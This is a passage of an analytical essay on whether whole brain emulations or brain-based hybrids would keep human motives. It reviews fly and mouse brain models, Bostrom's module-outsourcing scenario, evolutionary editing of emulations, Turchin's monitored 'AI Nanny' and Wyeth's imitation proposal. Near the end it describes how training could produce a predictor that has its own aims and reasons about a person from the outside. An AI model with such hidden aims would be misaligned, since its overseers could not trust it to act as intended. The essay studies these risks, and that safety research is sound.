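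The author answers with a dilemma. If human brains can do something important that AI cannot, a successful emulation project will put that ability into a computer before it finishes, and others can take it. If human brains have no such ability, it is hard to see how an emulation would get humanity out of danger. But an emulation might be worth having for its motives, which weakens the dilemma. A trustworthy overseer of AI could be useful without being cleverer than the systems it oversaw, though it would have to keep up with them. If emulations could never compete with purpose-built AI, as djbinder argues in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, partial emulations are less dangerous, and finished ones less valuable, than the essay's author thinks.

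There is little direct evidence of spillover. The author has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to neuroscience not having progressed very far. That may be right, but it also means the historical record cannot count against the claim. The network with a fly's wiring that learned to add whole numbers is a small example of the process, but its arithmetic does not improve on existing AI.

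### What existing models measured and what they trained

Builders of brain models already use training to fill gaps, some much more than others. The clearest cases are a fly brain model by Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), a model of the fly's visual system by Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), Eon Systems' embodied fly, a model of the mouse visual cortex, and Stanford University's planned human brain model.

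| Model | Measured | Trained, inferred or set by hand | Matches with real brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu's fly brain | Brain wiring | Each synapse's chemical type, inferred from images; simplified neurons | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Lappalainen's fly visual system | Wiring among 64 cell types | 734 values, trained on motion detection | Much of the activity in the motion pathway |
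| Eon's embodied fly | Brain wiring and body shape | Trained walking controllers; hand-set links between brain and body | No new test against neural recordings |
| Mouse visual cortex | Neurons' responses to visual images | The predictive network | Responses to new images; neuron types and locations |
| Stanford Digital Brain | Brain scans and behaviour of about 100 people (planned) | The predictive network (planned) | None yet |

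Shiu's model relies least on training. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the model, which Eon's own fly uses as a brain. It has roughly 50 million synaptic connections. A separate program used microscope images to infer which chemical each synapse releases, and that chemical determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. This step used machine learning to measure synapses, and researchers can check the results against real ones.

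To test the model, the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread through the wiring. Schons reports for Asimov Press that the resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is good evidence that a connectome can yield correct predictions without anyone training the model to behave like a fly. But the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with feeding. Human Progress gives the model an accuracy of 95% at predicting motor behaviour, but the behaviours tested, feeding and grooming, are a small part of what a fly does. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, which changes how a real fly responds to sugar.

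Lappalainen and colleagues filled the gaps in their visual model by training it to detect motion. This is training on overall function, the method the essay warns about. According to Eon Systems, the wiring and the task together were enough to predict neural activity across the fly's motion system. So training for a useful result had produced something close to the fly's own solution, at least in part.

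It probably helped that the measured wiring of the fly's visual system ruled out most of the solutions an unconstrained network could have found, and that the researchers could state what the circuit is for. Few parts of a human brain have such a well-defined function. Developers could train a substitute for part of the engineer's frontal lobe to plan bridges, but nobody can write down everything else the original tissue did for her, including whatever it contributed to her character.

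Eon's embodied fly has the most visible gap. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented it in March 2026, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company contrasts its approach with building AI. Eon's later account of the system is more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to Shiu's brain model, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body. Two types of neuron control steering, another controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. These are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has over 1,000 of them, and they work in groups.

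The walking controllers are slightly modified versions of ones that came with the virtual body and had been trained to imitate real flies. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each brain signal would affect movement, and they call such choices "somewhat arbitrary". Lappalainen's visual model is also connected to the brain, but Eon says the model's signals hardly affect what the fly does. The unembodied brain model had already produced the feeding and grooming responses, so adding the virtual body made the system more lifelike but provided little evidence that the brain was accurate.

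Neuroscientists made a similar criticism when Eon announced the fly. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail for him to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that even 300 neurons provide enough varied activity for a training program to convert into leg movements. As a control, he suggested replacing the connectome with random connections to see whether the behaviour changes. The Transmitter describes the training as reinforcement learning, which rewards success, while Eon calls it imitation learning, which copies examples. The criticism applies in either case, because the walking skill came from training.

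Builders can sometimes replace a trained part of an emulation with a measured one later. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body. The map indicates that much of the control of behaviour happens in local circuits, so Eon's trained controllers stand in for an important part of the animal. It also gives modellers some of the wiring data they would need to replace those controllers. The gap-filling argument allows for this sort of progress, but a commercial project whose trained part already works may have little reason to pay for a measured one.

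Researchers at Stanford Medicine and elsewhere trained an AI model on large datasets of recorded brain activity until it could predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images (Bai, 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*). According to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*, the model covers tens of thousands of neurons, works on new kinds of image and can also predict a neuron's type and location. The last result is a point in favour of training, because it suggests that a model can learn facts about anatomy from activity.

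Even so, predicting a neuron's activity is different from reproducing the circuit that causes it. In the terms of Zanichelli and colleagues, the trained network is a very good simulation of the visual cortex. An earlier model of the same region, included in Schons's survey, is closer to an emulation. It has about 52,000 explicit model neurons, and its makers estimated their connections from physiological data, then adjusted them to match recordings from living mice. An engineer building a larger emulation might reasonably prefer the trained network if it predicted better, and the finished system would then contain a learned module in place of the visual cortex.

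Stanford's project would apply the predictive method to people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), one scanner measures blood flow and oxygen at a scale of about a millimetre, and another technique tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. In the first experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one machine and then the other, so no recording will have both kinds of detail.

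A cubic millimetre of human brain contains tens of thousands of neurons on average, so the scans cannot distinguish one neuron from its neighbours. The team nevertheless proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scan does. It hopes that the detail will rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. This is an especially ambitious version of the gap-filling proposal, and the institute presents it as a hypothesis. The team will test the model on conditions and datasets not used in training, and compare it with simpler models. The most informative test would be a comparison with electrode recordings from patients who need brain implants for medical reasons, because a model could predict more scans correctly and still get the finer detail wrong.

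Such a model might not represent any particular person. Ruohan Zhang, quoted in University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, reserves the term "digital twin brain" for a model of a specific individual that stays connected to the living brain through data. A model trained on a hundred people would meet that standard only if researchers then fitted it closely to one of them. Stanford's stated aims are better neuroscience and medicine, for which a general model may be enough. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree even about whether models of this kind will help them understand how brains work.

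### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts much of the gap-filling argument but supports mapping the brain's wiring, which the argument seems to count against. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that better wiring maps would probably make the arrival of advanced AI safer. He expects them to reveal more about the brain's system of rewards and motives than about how it learns. Understanding rewards and motives could help people give AI good aims, while understanding how the brain learns would mainly make AI more capable.

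His reasons, which he sets out further in comments on the essay, rest on differences in how the two systems are built. He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. Researchers can investigate such an algorithm in a small sample, and tens of thousands of papers on mouse cortex already exist. A connectome would add little, because it shows what an animal has learned at one moment, not how it learns. Innate drives, in contrast, come from what he calls the Steering Subsystem, a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons with functions such as tracking loneliness. Scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so the whole system would take them centuries. With a connectome, they would know which groups to study first.

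Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing brain maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and developers then refine them with methods that include human feedback on their answers. Marblestone and Payne suspect that this refinement leaves a model's internal drives untouched. Knowing how the brain produces drives might help developers find better methods.

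The essay's author is not persuaded, because a project to emulate a whole human brain would map the cortex along with everything else, and publishing the map would make partial emulations easier to build. Human cortex might also reveal useful things that mouse cortex does not. The two writers trace part of their disagreement to strategy. The author mainly wants to delay powerful AI, and so opposes nearly anything that could speed it up. Byrnes thinks a long delay is very unlikely, and would accept a small risk of speeding AI up in return for a good chance of learning how to make it safe.

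They agree about projects that aim to create a true human emulation. Byrnes does not believe that anyone will emulate a brain without understanding it. He compares the attempt to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor, and says the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed that way. Engineers would have to work out the brain's algorithms and run those instead, and anyone who had worked them out could build neuromorphic AI.

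Byrnes's picture of the brain implies that the location of a trained replacement in a hybrid matters more than its size. Replacing a small group of neurons in the Steering Subsystem could change what a person cares about, while a much larger replacement in the visual cortex might leave her motives unchanged. The number of trained parts would then be a poor guide to how human a system was. But Byrnes's picture is a theory, and nobody knows the boundary between motives and learning well enough to guarantee that a particular replacement would leave a person's motives unchanged.

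### Constants and learning rules

Another reply is that builders can fill many gaps without training the emulation on its overall performance. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest training a program to predict function from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both. The program would learn, for example, how the size of a synapse or the shape of a neuron relates to its electrical behaviour. Engineers could then apply it to a brain they had scanned but whose activity they could not record. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Holler and colleagues (2021), who measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex and then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger, so researchers can infer something about a synapse's strength from a scan.

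This is still machine learning, but its target is a physical quantity. If the program's estimate of a synapse's strength is wrong, researchers can find the error by measuring more synapses. Training a whole emulation until it designs good bridges provides no such check, because errors in different parts can cancel out without affecting the bridges. The essay acknowledges that Holler and colleagues recovered one electrical property, but points out that a brain also depends on slower processes. Neurons change their shape and gene activity over minutes, hours and days, and these changes are much harder to predict from a scan. It is also uncertain how well relationships found in fish or mice would apply to people.

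The slower processes matter most because they govern learning. A constant, such as the strength of a synapse at the moment of scanning, describes the brain's present state. A learning rule determines how that state will change. Suppose an emulation starts with a synapse whose strength is wrong by an amount e. If everything else is right, the error in that synapse stays at e. Now suppose the starting strength is correct, but a trained learning rule makes every change slightly too large. Where the real brain would change the synapse by Δ, the emulation changes it by (1 + ε)Δ. After n changes in the same direction, the error is

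n × ε × Δ.

If ε is 2%, the error after ten changes is a fifth of one normal change. After 10,000, it is as large as 200 normal changes. Real synapses both strengthen and weaken, so many of the errors would cancel. But what a person has learned affects what she does and therefore what she learns next, which could make the errors grow faster than the formula implies. Either way, a short test would miss the problem, as with the model that is human for 30 seconds.

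A wrong constant can still do damage, particularly if it applies to every neuron of one type, as the trained values in Lappalainen's model do. But it is easier to find than a wrong learning rule, because researchers can compare a constant with a brief recording, while testing a rule requires them to follow living tissue for as long as the rule takes to act. They could reduce the risk of a wrong rule by taking its form from experiments on real synapses and fitting only its rates. They would then have a few constants to check, instead of a trained network whose behaviour outside its training data nobody could predict.

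The minimal definition of a brain emulation requires no learning rule, so a project could meet it with measured wiring and fitted constants. That project would have a good claim to have copied a brain as it was at one moment. To turn the copy into a person who could hold a job, its builders would have to add learning. If they trained the learning rule from scratch, the emulated engineer would resemble the version of her with a trained hippocampus, except that the trained part would operate in every synapse that learns. Shiu's and Eon's fly models do not learn from experience, so they provide no evidence of how serious this would be.

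## Emulations that change one part at a time

Even if builders get the learning rules right and the emulated civil engineer starts out as a faithful copy, she might not remain one. An old worry about emulations is that they would change in small steps, each of which seemed sensible to whoever took it, until little of the original person was left.

### A market in mental abilities

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers. Some people become uploads (his word for emulated people) and make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate single mental abilities as modules and connect modules from different minds. The modules may need training before they can communicate. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the others and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards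 the standard.

An upload then has less and less reason to keep her own faculties. She can rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts and hire a language module to phrase her thoughts. An executive module can scan her goals and manage her affairs. Some uploads would prefer to keep doing these things themselves, and Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. But he expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them over time.

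Inefficiency could put an upload at a serious disadvantage, even though a person today loses very little by knitting a cardigan. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, so their population could double in days. Bostrom expects that without limits on copying, their incomes would fall until they could barely afford to make more copies. A small difference in efficiency would then determine which uploads multiplied.

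As an illustration, suppose that outsourcers begin as 1% of the population and gain on everyone else by a fraction s in each round of copying. To reach 99%, the ratio of outsourcers to others has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of rounds this takes is

n = ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s).

An advantage of 10% would take about 96 rounds, or roughly three months at one round a day. An advantage of 1% would take about 920 rounds, or roughly two and a half years. This assumes that the advantage never shrinks and that nobody intervenes.

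Bostrom doubts that uploads could prevent this by keeping outsourcers from appearing. They could check every copy against its original, which would catch random errors. But new combinations of modules can have effects that nobody predicted, and some of the people scanned at the start would willingly outsource anything that helped them multiply. He thinks a ban would be inefficient, because outsourcing would be the best way to do many tasks, and prefers to tax it and subsidise the kinds of mind worth preserving. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control the process.

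### Lost consciousness and changed motives

Bostrom's main fear is that nobody would be left to benefit from the efficiency. Most people assume that corporations and states have no feelings beyond those of the people in them, and large assemblies of modules might also have no feelings of their own. A society of such assemblies could be rich and technologically advanced yet contain no one whose welfare mattered. In a second scenario, workers stay conscious, but humour, love and play disappear because they bring no economic advantage.

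The emulation-first argument depends instead on what the system will try to do. A changed system could lose its consciousness and keep its motives, or the reverse. If the engineer replaced her language faculty with an unconscious module, she might pursue the same aims as before. If she kept all her feelings but let an executive module rank her goals, she might start to act on aims that were not quite hers.

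The executive module is therefore the one that matters most for safety. If it misinterpreted her goals, she would act on the error, and she would no longer be using the faculty most likely to detect it.

### Breeding modified emulations

Selling a module requires knowing enough about the brain to separate that module from the rest. The trial-and-error improvement that Salamon and Shulman expect requires much less knowledge. They compare the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that its own programmers struggle to change it, but evolution improved the brain anyway. In an evolutionary search, engineers would make a different small change to each of many copies, give them all the same tests, keep the best performers, delete the rest and repeat the process.

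This procedure selects for whatever the tests measure. If the operators scored the engineer's copies on bridge design, her concern for the people who cross the bridges would survive only as long as it helped the score, or by luck. Salamon's warning about how quickly edited brains can become inhuman applies especially here, because the operators could keep a change that raised the score without knowing what else it did.

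A search like this would be slowed by the need to test whether each mind has become a better engineer, since the mind needs time to work on hard problems. Emulated observers running at the same speed would have as much time to watch it. Operators could also leave long gaps between generations, so that each improved generation could work out how to produce the next with less damage to its values. Or they could stop once the emulations were somewhat cleverer than people, and ask them to find a safer route from there.

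All of these precautions fail if a rival skips them, so they would work best if one organisation controlled the technology or a regulator supervised everyone who had it. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so the search would create and delete a great many damaged people. This also makes it difficult to choose volunteers, because anyone willing to have this done to copies of herself might not be unusually careful about other things.

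The result would probably still have some human motives, because the search starts from a human. But partly corrupted human values could produce a wide range of bad outcomes short of extinction, and the search could strengthen whatever malice the original person had.

### Joining minds

Engineers could also change an emulation by connecting it to another one. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine an economist linked to a physicist. Their fields may be connected in a way that only someone who knows both can see. The two could find this connection by talking only if they already suspected it existed, while a joined mind might notice it immediately.

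In a living brain, 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two hemispheres, and Sotala and Valpola guess that joining two people's brains would take at least millions of connections. The brain implants they describe had about a hundred electrodes. Emulations would not have this problem. If two ran on the same computer, linking a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be no different from linking two neurons in the same brain.

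The two minds would still have to learn what each other's signals meant. For an exocortex, an artificial extension that a brain learns to use as part of itself, Sotala and Valpola expect this learning to take at least days, and more likely months or years. After that, two people whose extensions used the same interface could connect immediately, like strangers who speak the same language. Bostrom's common standard could therefore develop simply because people found it convenient.

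An exocortex could also come to replace the cortex it extends. As the original cortex aged, the exocortex would take over its work, until most of the person's thinking happened there. Sotala and Valpola note that regions outside the cortex would need separate replacements. On Byrnes's theory of the brain, those regions include the sources of innate drives, so this kind of hybrid might keep human drives long after its cortex had become artificial.

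Merging affects motives more directly. Two minds might merge because they shared a goal, since merging would prove to each that the other was committed to it. But two communists might discover after merging that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Sotala and Valpola warn that the combination could produce unexpected preferences that neither mind had before.

Competition could make such mergers common. If one worker is a tenth of a percent better than the next best and is willing to be copied, every employer in the field might choose copies of that worker. The same would apply to minds willing to merge, if merging made them more productive. Sotala and Valpola therefore suggest that much of the population might end up not caring about keeping a separate identity. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes a similar pressure towards groups of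 related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could more easily override human values, though its unity might also help solve global coordination problems.

### Distilling an emulation

An employer who wanted a cheaper engineer could distil the emulation instead of altering it. This could probably save a lot of computing power, because a detailed simulation uses most of its computation to model the chemistry and electricity of individual cells. Some estimates of the computing power needed for human thinking are hundreds of times lower than what is needed to simulate those cells.

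Engineers can train the new network to match only what she says and does, or to match the activity of her neurons as well. The second method gives the network far more to learn from, even though much of the activity is repetitive. Someone who talks for an hour without a break says about 9,000 words, but if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fires once a second, they fire about 310 trillion times in that hour. Internal recordings also allow engineers to work region by region, which they can't do from behaviour alone because behaviour reflects only the output of the whole brain. They can train a substitute for one region on the signals that enter and leave it, then put it into the emulation and check whether the neighbouring regions behave as before.

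Neither method makes it easy to capture how a person changes over months. To teach a network the next few seconds of the engineer's behaviour, developers can run thousands of copies of her in parallel, each in a different situation. But to find out how a year of work would change her opinions, they have to run at least one copy through the whole year in sequence. If an emulation costs $20,000 an hour to run at human speed, a single year costs about $175 million and shows only one way that year could have gone. Someone also has to live through it, so collecting the training data is also a moral problem.

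An employer would therefore probably get a network that could imitate the engineer well for an hour long before one that could do so for a year. An hour is enough for many jobs, so the employer could restart the network from the same point for each task. Nobody would then find out how it would have changed if it had kept learning.

### A business reason for every stage

The engineer's operators could turn a faithful emulation into a trained system with a small copied core, one step at a time, and have an ordinary commercial reason for each step.

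At stage 0 they run her unmodified because clients are paying for her judgment. They can already choose which version of her to run. They will probably save her on a morning when she is rested and keen, and use copies started from that state for all her work.

They add tool models at stage 1 because it is wasteful to have an expensive emulation do calculations that a cheap program can do. Over time, the emulation gets out of practice at whatever she no longer does, and she may come to consider only the designs the tools suggest.

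At stage 2, an operator discovers that adjusting a few settings lets the emulation concentrate for twelve hours without getting bored, and can then apply the same settings to every copy. But boredom may also have made her question badly written briefs, so the adjustment could change which orders she accepts.

With the trained hippocampus at stage 3, the operators can load a project's files directly into her memory. All her copies can remember what one of them learned the day before. The module now helps determine which of her experiences she remembers, and her later opinions will depend on those memories.

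One reason to prune at stage 4 is to reduce hardware costs. An emulation who never walks or eats does not seem to need the tissue that controls those activities. She also does not obviously need whatever makes her enjoy novels or worry about her status among colleagues. Some of these circuits may be idle while she works. Others might contribute to sympathy or caution without affecting her work on bridges over the next month.

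By stage 5, the trained parts do most of the system's work, while the remaining emulated brain tissue accounts for most of the running cost. The operators keep the one part they have failed to replace, perhaps her sense of when a structure looks wrong. That part still comes from her, but it may have no influence over the system's goals.

At each stage the operators would naturally compare the new version with the one it replaces. To see how far the engineer had changed from the original, they would have to keep running the original long after its work stopped justifying the expense. Eth's reply that emulations would refuse to become agents they did not want to be is also weaker here, because the engineer who agrees to the change at stage 4 has already been altered by stages 2 and 3. No one has to be reckless for this sequence to happen, though whether many small risks add up to a large one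 is a separate question.

### Hanson's case that emulations would stay human

Robin Hanson thinks a sequence like this would stall near its beginning. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that people will still understand brains poorly when emulations arrive, so emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". He expects a thousand or so useful tweaks. According to a 2016 review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, he allows that they might at most double an emulation's IQ before further changes brought little benefit. On this view, stage 2 would happen quickly and the later stages would not follow for a long time.

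Hanson's *How Does Brain Code Differ?* explains why brains should be hard to redesign. Programmers have plenty of computer memory, so they usually write a new function in a new file and keep its links to the old code few. The resulting software is easy to separate into parts but not very well organised. Evolution could not add capacity as freely, because brain tissue is heavy and uses a lot of energy. A new ability required growing more tissue, deleting an old ability, or finding a more compact way to do everything. Over a very long time, this produced a tightly integrated system with dense connections. It tolerates damage and handles general problems well, but its parts are hard to extract and use alone.

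So emulations and ordinary software would suit different jobs. A brain uses all its parts even for a simple step-by-step calculation, so software is more efficient for small, self-contained tasks and for those that change quickly. Brains do better where a decision depends on many other decisions. Hanson therefore expects emulations to manage the big picture while software handles the details. The engineer would rent arithmetic, as in Bostrom's scenario, but she would use it as a tool and keep her own brain, so Stage 1 would be stable.

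Rafal Smigrodzki challenged this view in a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016). He argued that brains are modular, and that people can already move a limb through a few hundred electrodes and some software, bypassing large parts of the brain's movement system. He also thought brains organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles, which scientists with access to every cell of an emulation could discover. Hanson answered that one example does not show that brains are more modular than most software. He compared the task to working out a general financial program from dozens of old ones by studying only their machine-readable versions, not the code people wrote.

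Some medical evidence suggests that brains are not too delicate to alter. People can function after losing an entire hemisphere, and electrical stimulation seems to improve some narrow abilities. But a tangled system with a lot of redundancy would survive many changes and benefit from few of them, which is roughly what Hanson expects.

His assumptions about AI have held up less well. Hanson predicted that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities, and in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) he estimated that they would need two to four centuries to reach that level. De novo AI is already far ahead of that schedule, and no human emulation exists. He also mainly compared brains with hand-written software, whereas today's trained AI systems are tangled, general and good at work that depends on a lot of context. If trained systems can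 also manage the big picture, they can do the work for which Hanson thought emulations would be needed.

This could leave the emulation unmodified but unimportant. An employer who can rent a capable AI to do the engineer's work has little reason to rebuild her hippocampus, so she would stay human.

Training also avoids the problem of poor understanding, since builders can train a substitute for a brain region without the theory Hanson expects them to lack. The dense connections remain an obstacle, because the substitute has to work with every region it communicates with.

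Even Hanson expects emulations to change eventually. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* he writes that the emulation economy would gradually develop larger modifications and better ways to separate useful parts of the brain. Developers of ordinary robots would then build in subsystems that resembled those parts. Hanson's *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* describes later software that combines both kinds of design, and counts this as a benefit because the distant future would inherit more from human minds. He and Bostrom both describe a slow mixing of human and artificial parts, but they disagree about how soon it would start and how much people should regret it.

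How slow this change would be depends on whether it is measured in calendar time or in the emulations' own experience. Hanson suggests that the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two in calendar time. At a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, that is one or two thousand years of experience, enough for a civilisation of fairly ordinary minds to rise and decline. If hardware limited emulations to about five times human speed, two years would hold only ten years of experience. In either case, ordinary people would see emulations stay human for only a year or two.

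### What would decide between them

Bostrom concedes that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient arrangement. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. Common standards would then be almost useless, and buyers would naturally choose complete minds. But he sees no good reason to be confident that human-sized bundles are most efficient, because the human mind may be the best design only for biological brains. Some other design may do better once engineers can copy modules freely and send large amounts of data between minds.

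Much depends on the cost of making a new part fit. Suppose that fitting a module into the engineer's brain costs C once, and that it then saves g dollars per hour for each of N copies. After h hours of work, the change has paid for itself if

N × h × g > C.

If a module saves only one dollar an hour per copy, a million copies repay a fitting cost of $100 million in a hundred hours. Copying therefore favours Bostrom's side, since at that scale fitting a module may be worthwhile even in a very tangled brain. Copying doesn't help if the fitting fails, or if the module seems to work and then goes wrong six months later in every copy at once.

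Experiments could measure how tangled brains are. Given a faithful emulation of a small animal, researchers could replace one region with a trained module, count how many other regions they had to adjust before the emulation behaved normally again, and see how long it stayed normal. Outsourcing would look practical if most replacements needed only nearby adjustments, while Hanson's view would gain a lot of support if each one required changes throughout the brain. Current fly models cannot settle this because there is no faithful fly emulation to compare them with.

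Some emulations might also have a commercial reason to stay unchanged. Some customers, such as a family or a court that wanted a specific witness, might pay for a particular person and object to any alteration. Bostrom's hobbyists might survive in such niches, though probably not as a large share of the population.

It is unclear whether safety would be better served by skills and motives being separate in the brain or entangled. If they are separate, operators could replace the engineer's arithmetic without affecting her conscience, but they could also remove her conscience and keep her skills. If they are thoroughly entangled, an employer could not remove her conscience without making her a worse engineer, which gives her motives some protection. But every attempt to make her a better engineer might also disturb her conscience.

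## Mixed systems as a deliberate route to safety

Some writers would deliberately build a mixed system. They expect a human-like machine to be easier to trust than other AI, but they think a complete copy of a brain would arrive too late, have too many human faults, or be too hard to understand. They would copy only the human features they think safety depends on, and train or program the rest.

### A mind assembled from blocks

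In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a working draft from about 2018, Alexey Turchin assumes that nobody will find a way to make self-improving superintelligence safe. The world would then need a more limited AI to watch for dangerous projects and stop them, and he proposes an emulated person for this job. Because brain scanning lags far behind AI, he suggests modelling the mind at a higher level instead.

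Engineers would build a set of blocks and connect them as the corresponding parts of a human brain are connected. Each block could use any kind of machine learning, as long as it gave the right outputs for its inputs. A block for the hippocampus would not have to work like a hippocampus, and Turchin mentions a chip designed to replace one in this way. Engineers could add scanned regions as they became available. They would then adjust this generic mind until it behaved like a chosen person, which Turchin calls sideloading. He admits that it is unclear how to give it the person's memories without repeating her education. The emulated civil engineer with a trained hippocampus would be a typical product of this method.

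Turchin expects human motives to carry over because he thinks people become human mainly through what they learn. He cites children who grew up among animals and never acquired language, and people with large brain abnormalities who behave mostly as others do. If he is right, a blank network with roughly the layout of a brain would become human when raised on human examples, which its builders would have to choose with great care. But the children's cases show only that human company is necessary, not that it is sufficient, since all of these children had human brains. On Byrnes's theory, a blank network would also lack the innate circuits that give people their drives.

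The mind would run inside a scaffold of narrow AI programs, each limited to particular tasks. These would record its stream of thought, keep its emotions within limits, reward useful behaviour and look for signs of mental illness. They are supposed to correct failings that Turchin expects in any emulated person, including rage, depression and a desire for power. He would leave some emotion in place, because a mind without any would no longer be human. Somebody would have to decide how much, though, and an engineer may be trustworthy partly because she gets angry at a client who falsifies safety tests.

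Turchin also sees that the method could defeat its own purpose. He considers an emulation safe partly because, at an estimated 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, it is too large and tangled for the emulated person to understand and rewrite. Blocks with known functions would be much easier to improve. He suggests encrypting their contents, but concedes that a model of the mind that was too simple and effective would be the general AI he wants to prevent.

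### Trained regions that give way to measured ones

*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, also divides the brain into modules, but it ties each module to brain data. Gwern was inspired by Moravecian uploading, an old idea in which one models a neuron until the model predicts it accurately, replaces the neuron with the model, and goes on to the next. He applies the same piece-by-piece approach to whole brain regions.

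Brain data are fragmentary and hard to combine. Researchers might have a recording of a single neuron from one mouse, an EEG (a measurement of the whole brain's electrical activity) from a second, and part of a wiring diagram from a third. For some regions, they have almost no data from any animal. Gwern expects that a single giant network trained on all the available data would produce nonsense for those regions.

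Gwern would give each brain region its own network, or train one network that receives a label for the region and individual to be modeled. Each regional model must reproduce the recordings from its own region, and all of them together must reproduce measurements of the whole brain, such as an EEG, or even the person's score on a personality questionnaire. The regions exchange compressed summaries of their activity, and training adjusts the summaries and the connections until the whole system reproduces the whole-brain measurements. Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" about the details of this step.

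Builders could later replace a trained region with a scan-based or biologically realistic simulation, while still using trained networks to connect the parts and fill in for unknown areas. Gwern's builders would thus go through stages like the civil engineer's, but in reverse.

To emulate a particular person, researchers would first train the model on as many people as possible, then scan the most informative parts of her brain until their budget ran out. Gwern thinks these parts might be a small fraction of the brain. People share nearly all their genes and much of their experience. He also argues that personal identity survives huge changes in most of the brain, though damage to a few regions, such as the prefrontal cortex, can easily destroy it.

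Gwern's argument is about feasibility, and he does not claim the result would be safe. Human motives would presumably carry over to the extent that brain data constrained the model of the regions responsible for them. In early versions, modeling those regions would involve the most guesswork, since existing brain maps omit many of them.

### Copying a person by prediction

The imitation proposal starts from the person's behaviour. Cole Wyeth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend), argues in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) that a more capable agent can share the aims of a less capable one. His example is a faster emulation of a person, which would probably care about its original at least a little, and in some cases almost perfectly. Wyeth suspects that emulation is essentially the only way to get this result. He thinks a person's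 values are about as complex as her mind, so finding out exactly what she values requires running that mind.

Without a brain scanner, developers would have to reach the same result by recording what a person does in many situations and training a network to predict her next action. They would hope that the network learns to do this by simulating her. If it did, it would also behave as she would in situations outside the training data, because the simulation would face them with the same "brain".

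Wyeth takes seriously an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that an alien actress who can predict what a person will do must be smarter than that person. If the engineer would word an email a certain way one time in a thousand, a simulation of her could produce an email in one run but would need many thousands of runs to estimate that probability. Training normally gives a network a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to the action she actually took. A network that ran one simulation and assigned all its probability to the result would usually be wrong and receive an enormous penalty. Training could therefore favour something inside the network that was cleverer than she was and reasoned about her from the outside. It might have its own aims, and nobody could rely on it to act like her in a new situation.

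Wyeth's solution is to make the prediction easier. If her next action is almost certain given the available data, a single run of the simulation is enough, and being cleverer doesn't help. He would therefore give the network detailed recordings from her brain and body. If these were completely up to date, the network could read off a decision she had already made, so the developers would supply older and older recordings as training went on. The network would then have to work out more and more of her thinking for itself.

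This works only if the network has no reason to model the rest of the world, which Wyeth calls the biggest obstacle to the plan. Let a be the person's next action, z the data that the network receives about her, and w the state of everything else. The data screen off the outside world if

P(a | z, w) = P(a | z),

so that knowing w would not improve the prediction. If the engineer is on the phone and the network cannot hear the call, the condition fails. What she writes down depends on the caller, so training would reward the network for modelling the caller too, and then whatever influences the caller. Older brain recordings make this worse, because more can happen to her after the recording ends. The developers would have to capture everything that reached her senses in the meantime. Wyeth proposes a very carefully constructed environment for the training and does not know how hard it would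 be to build.

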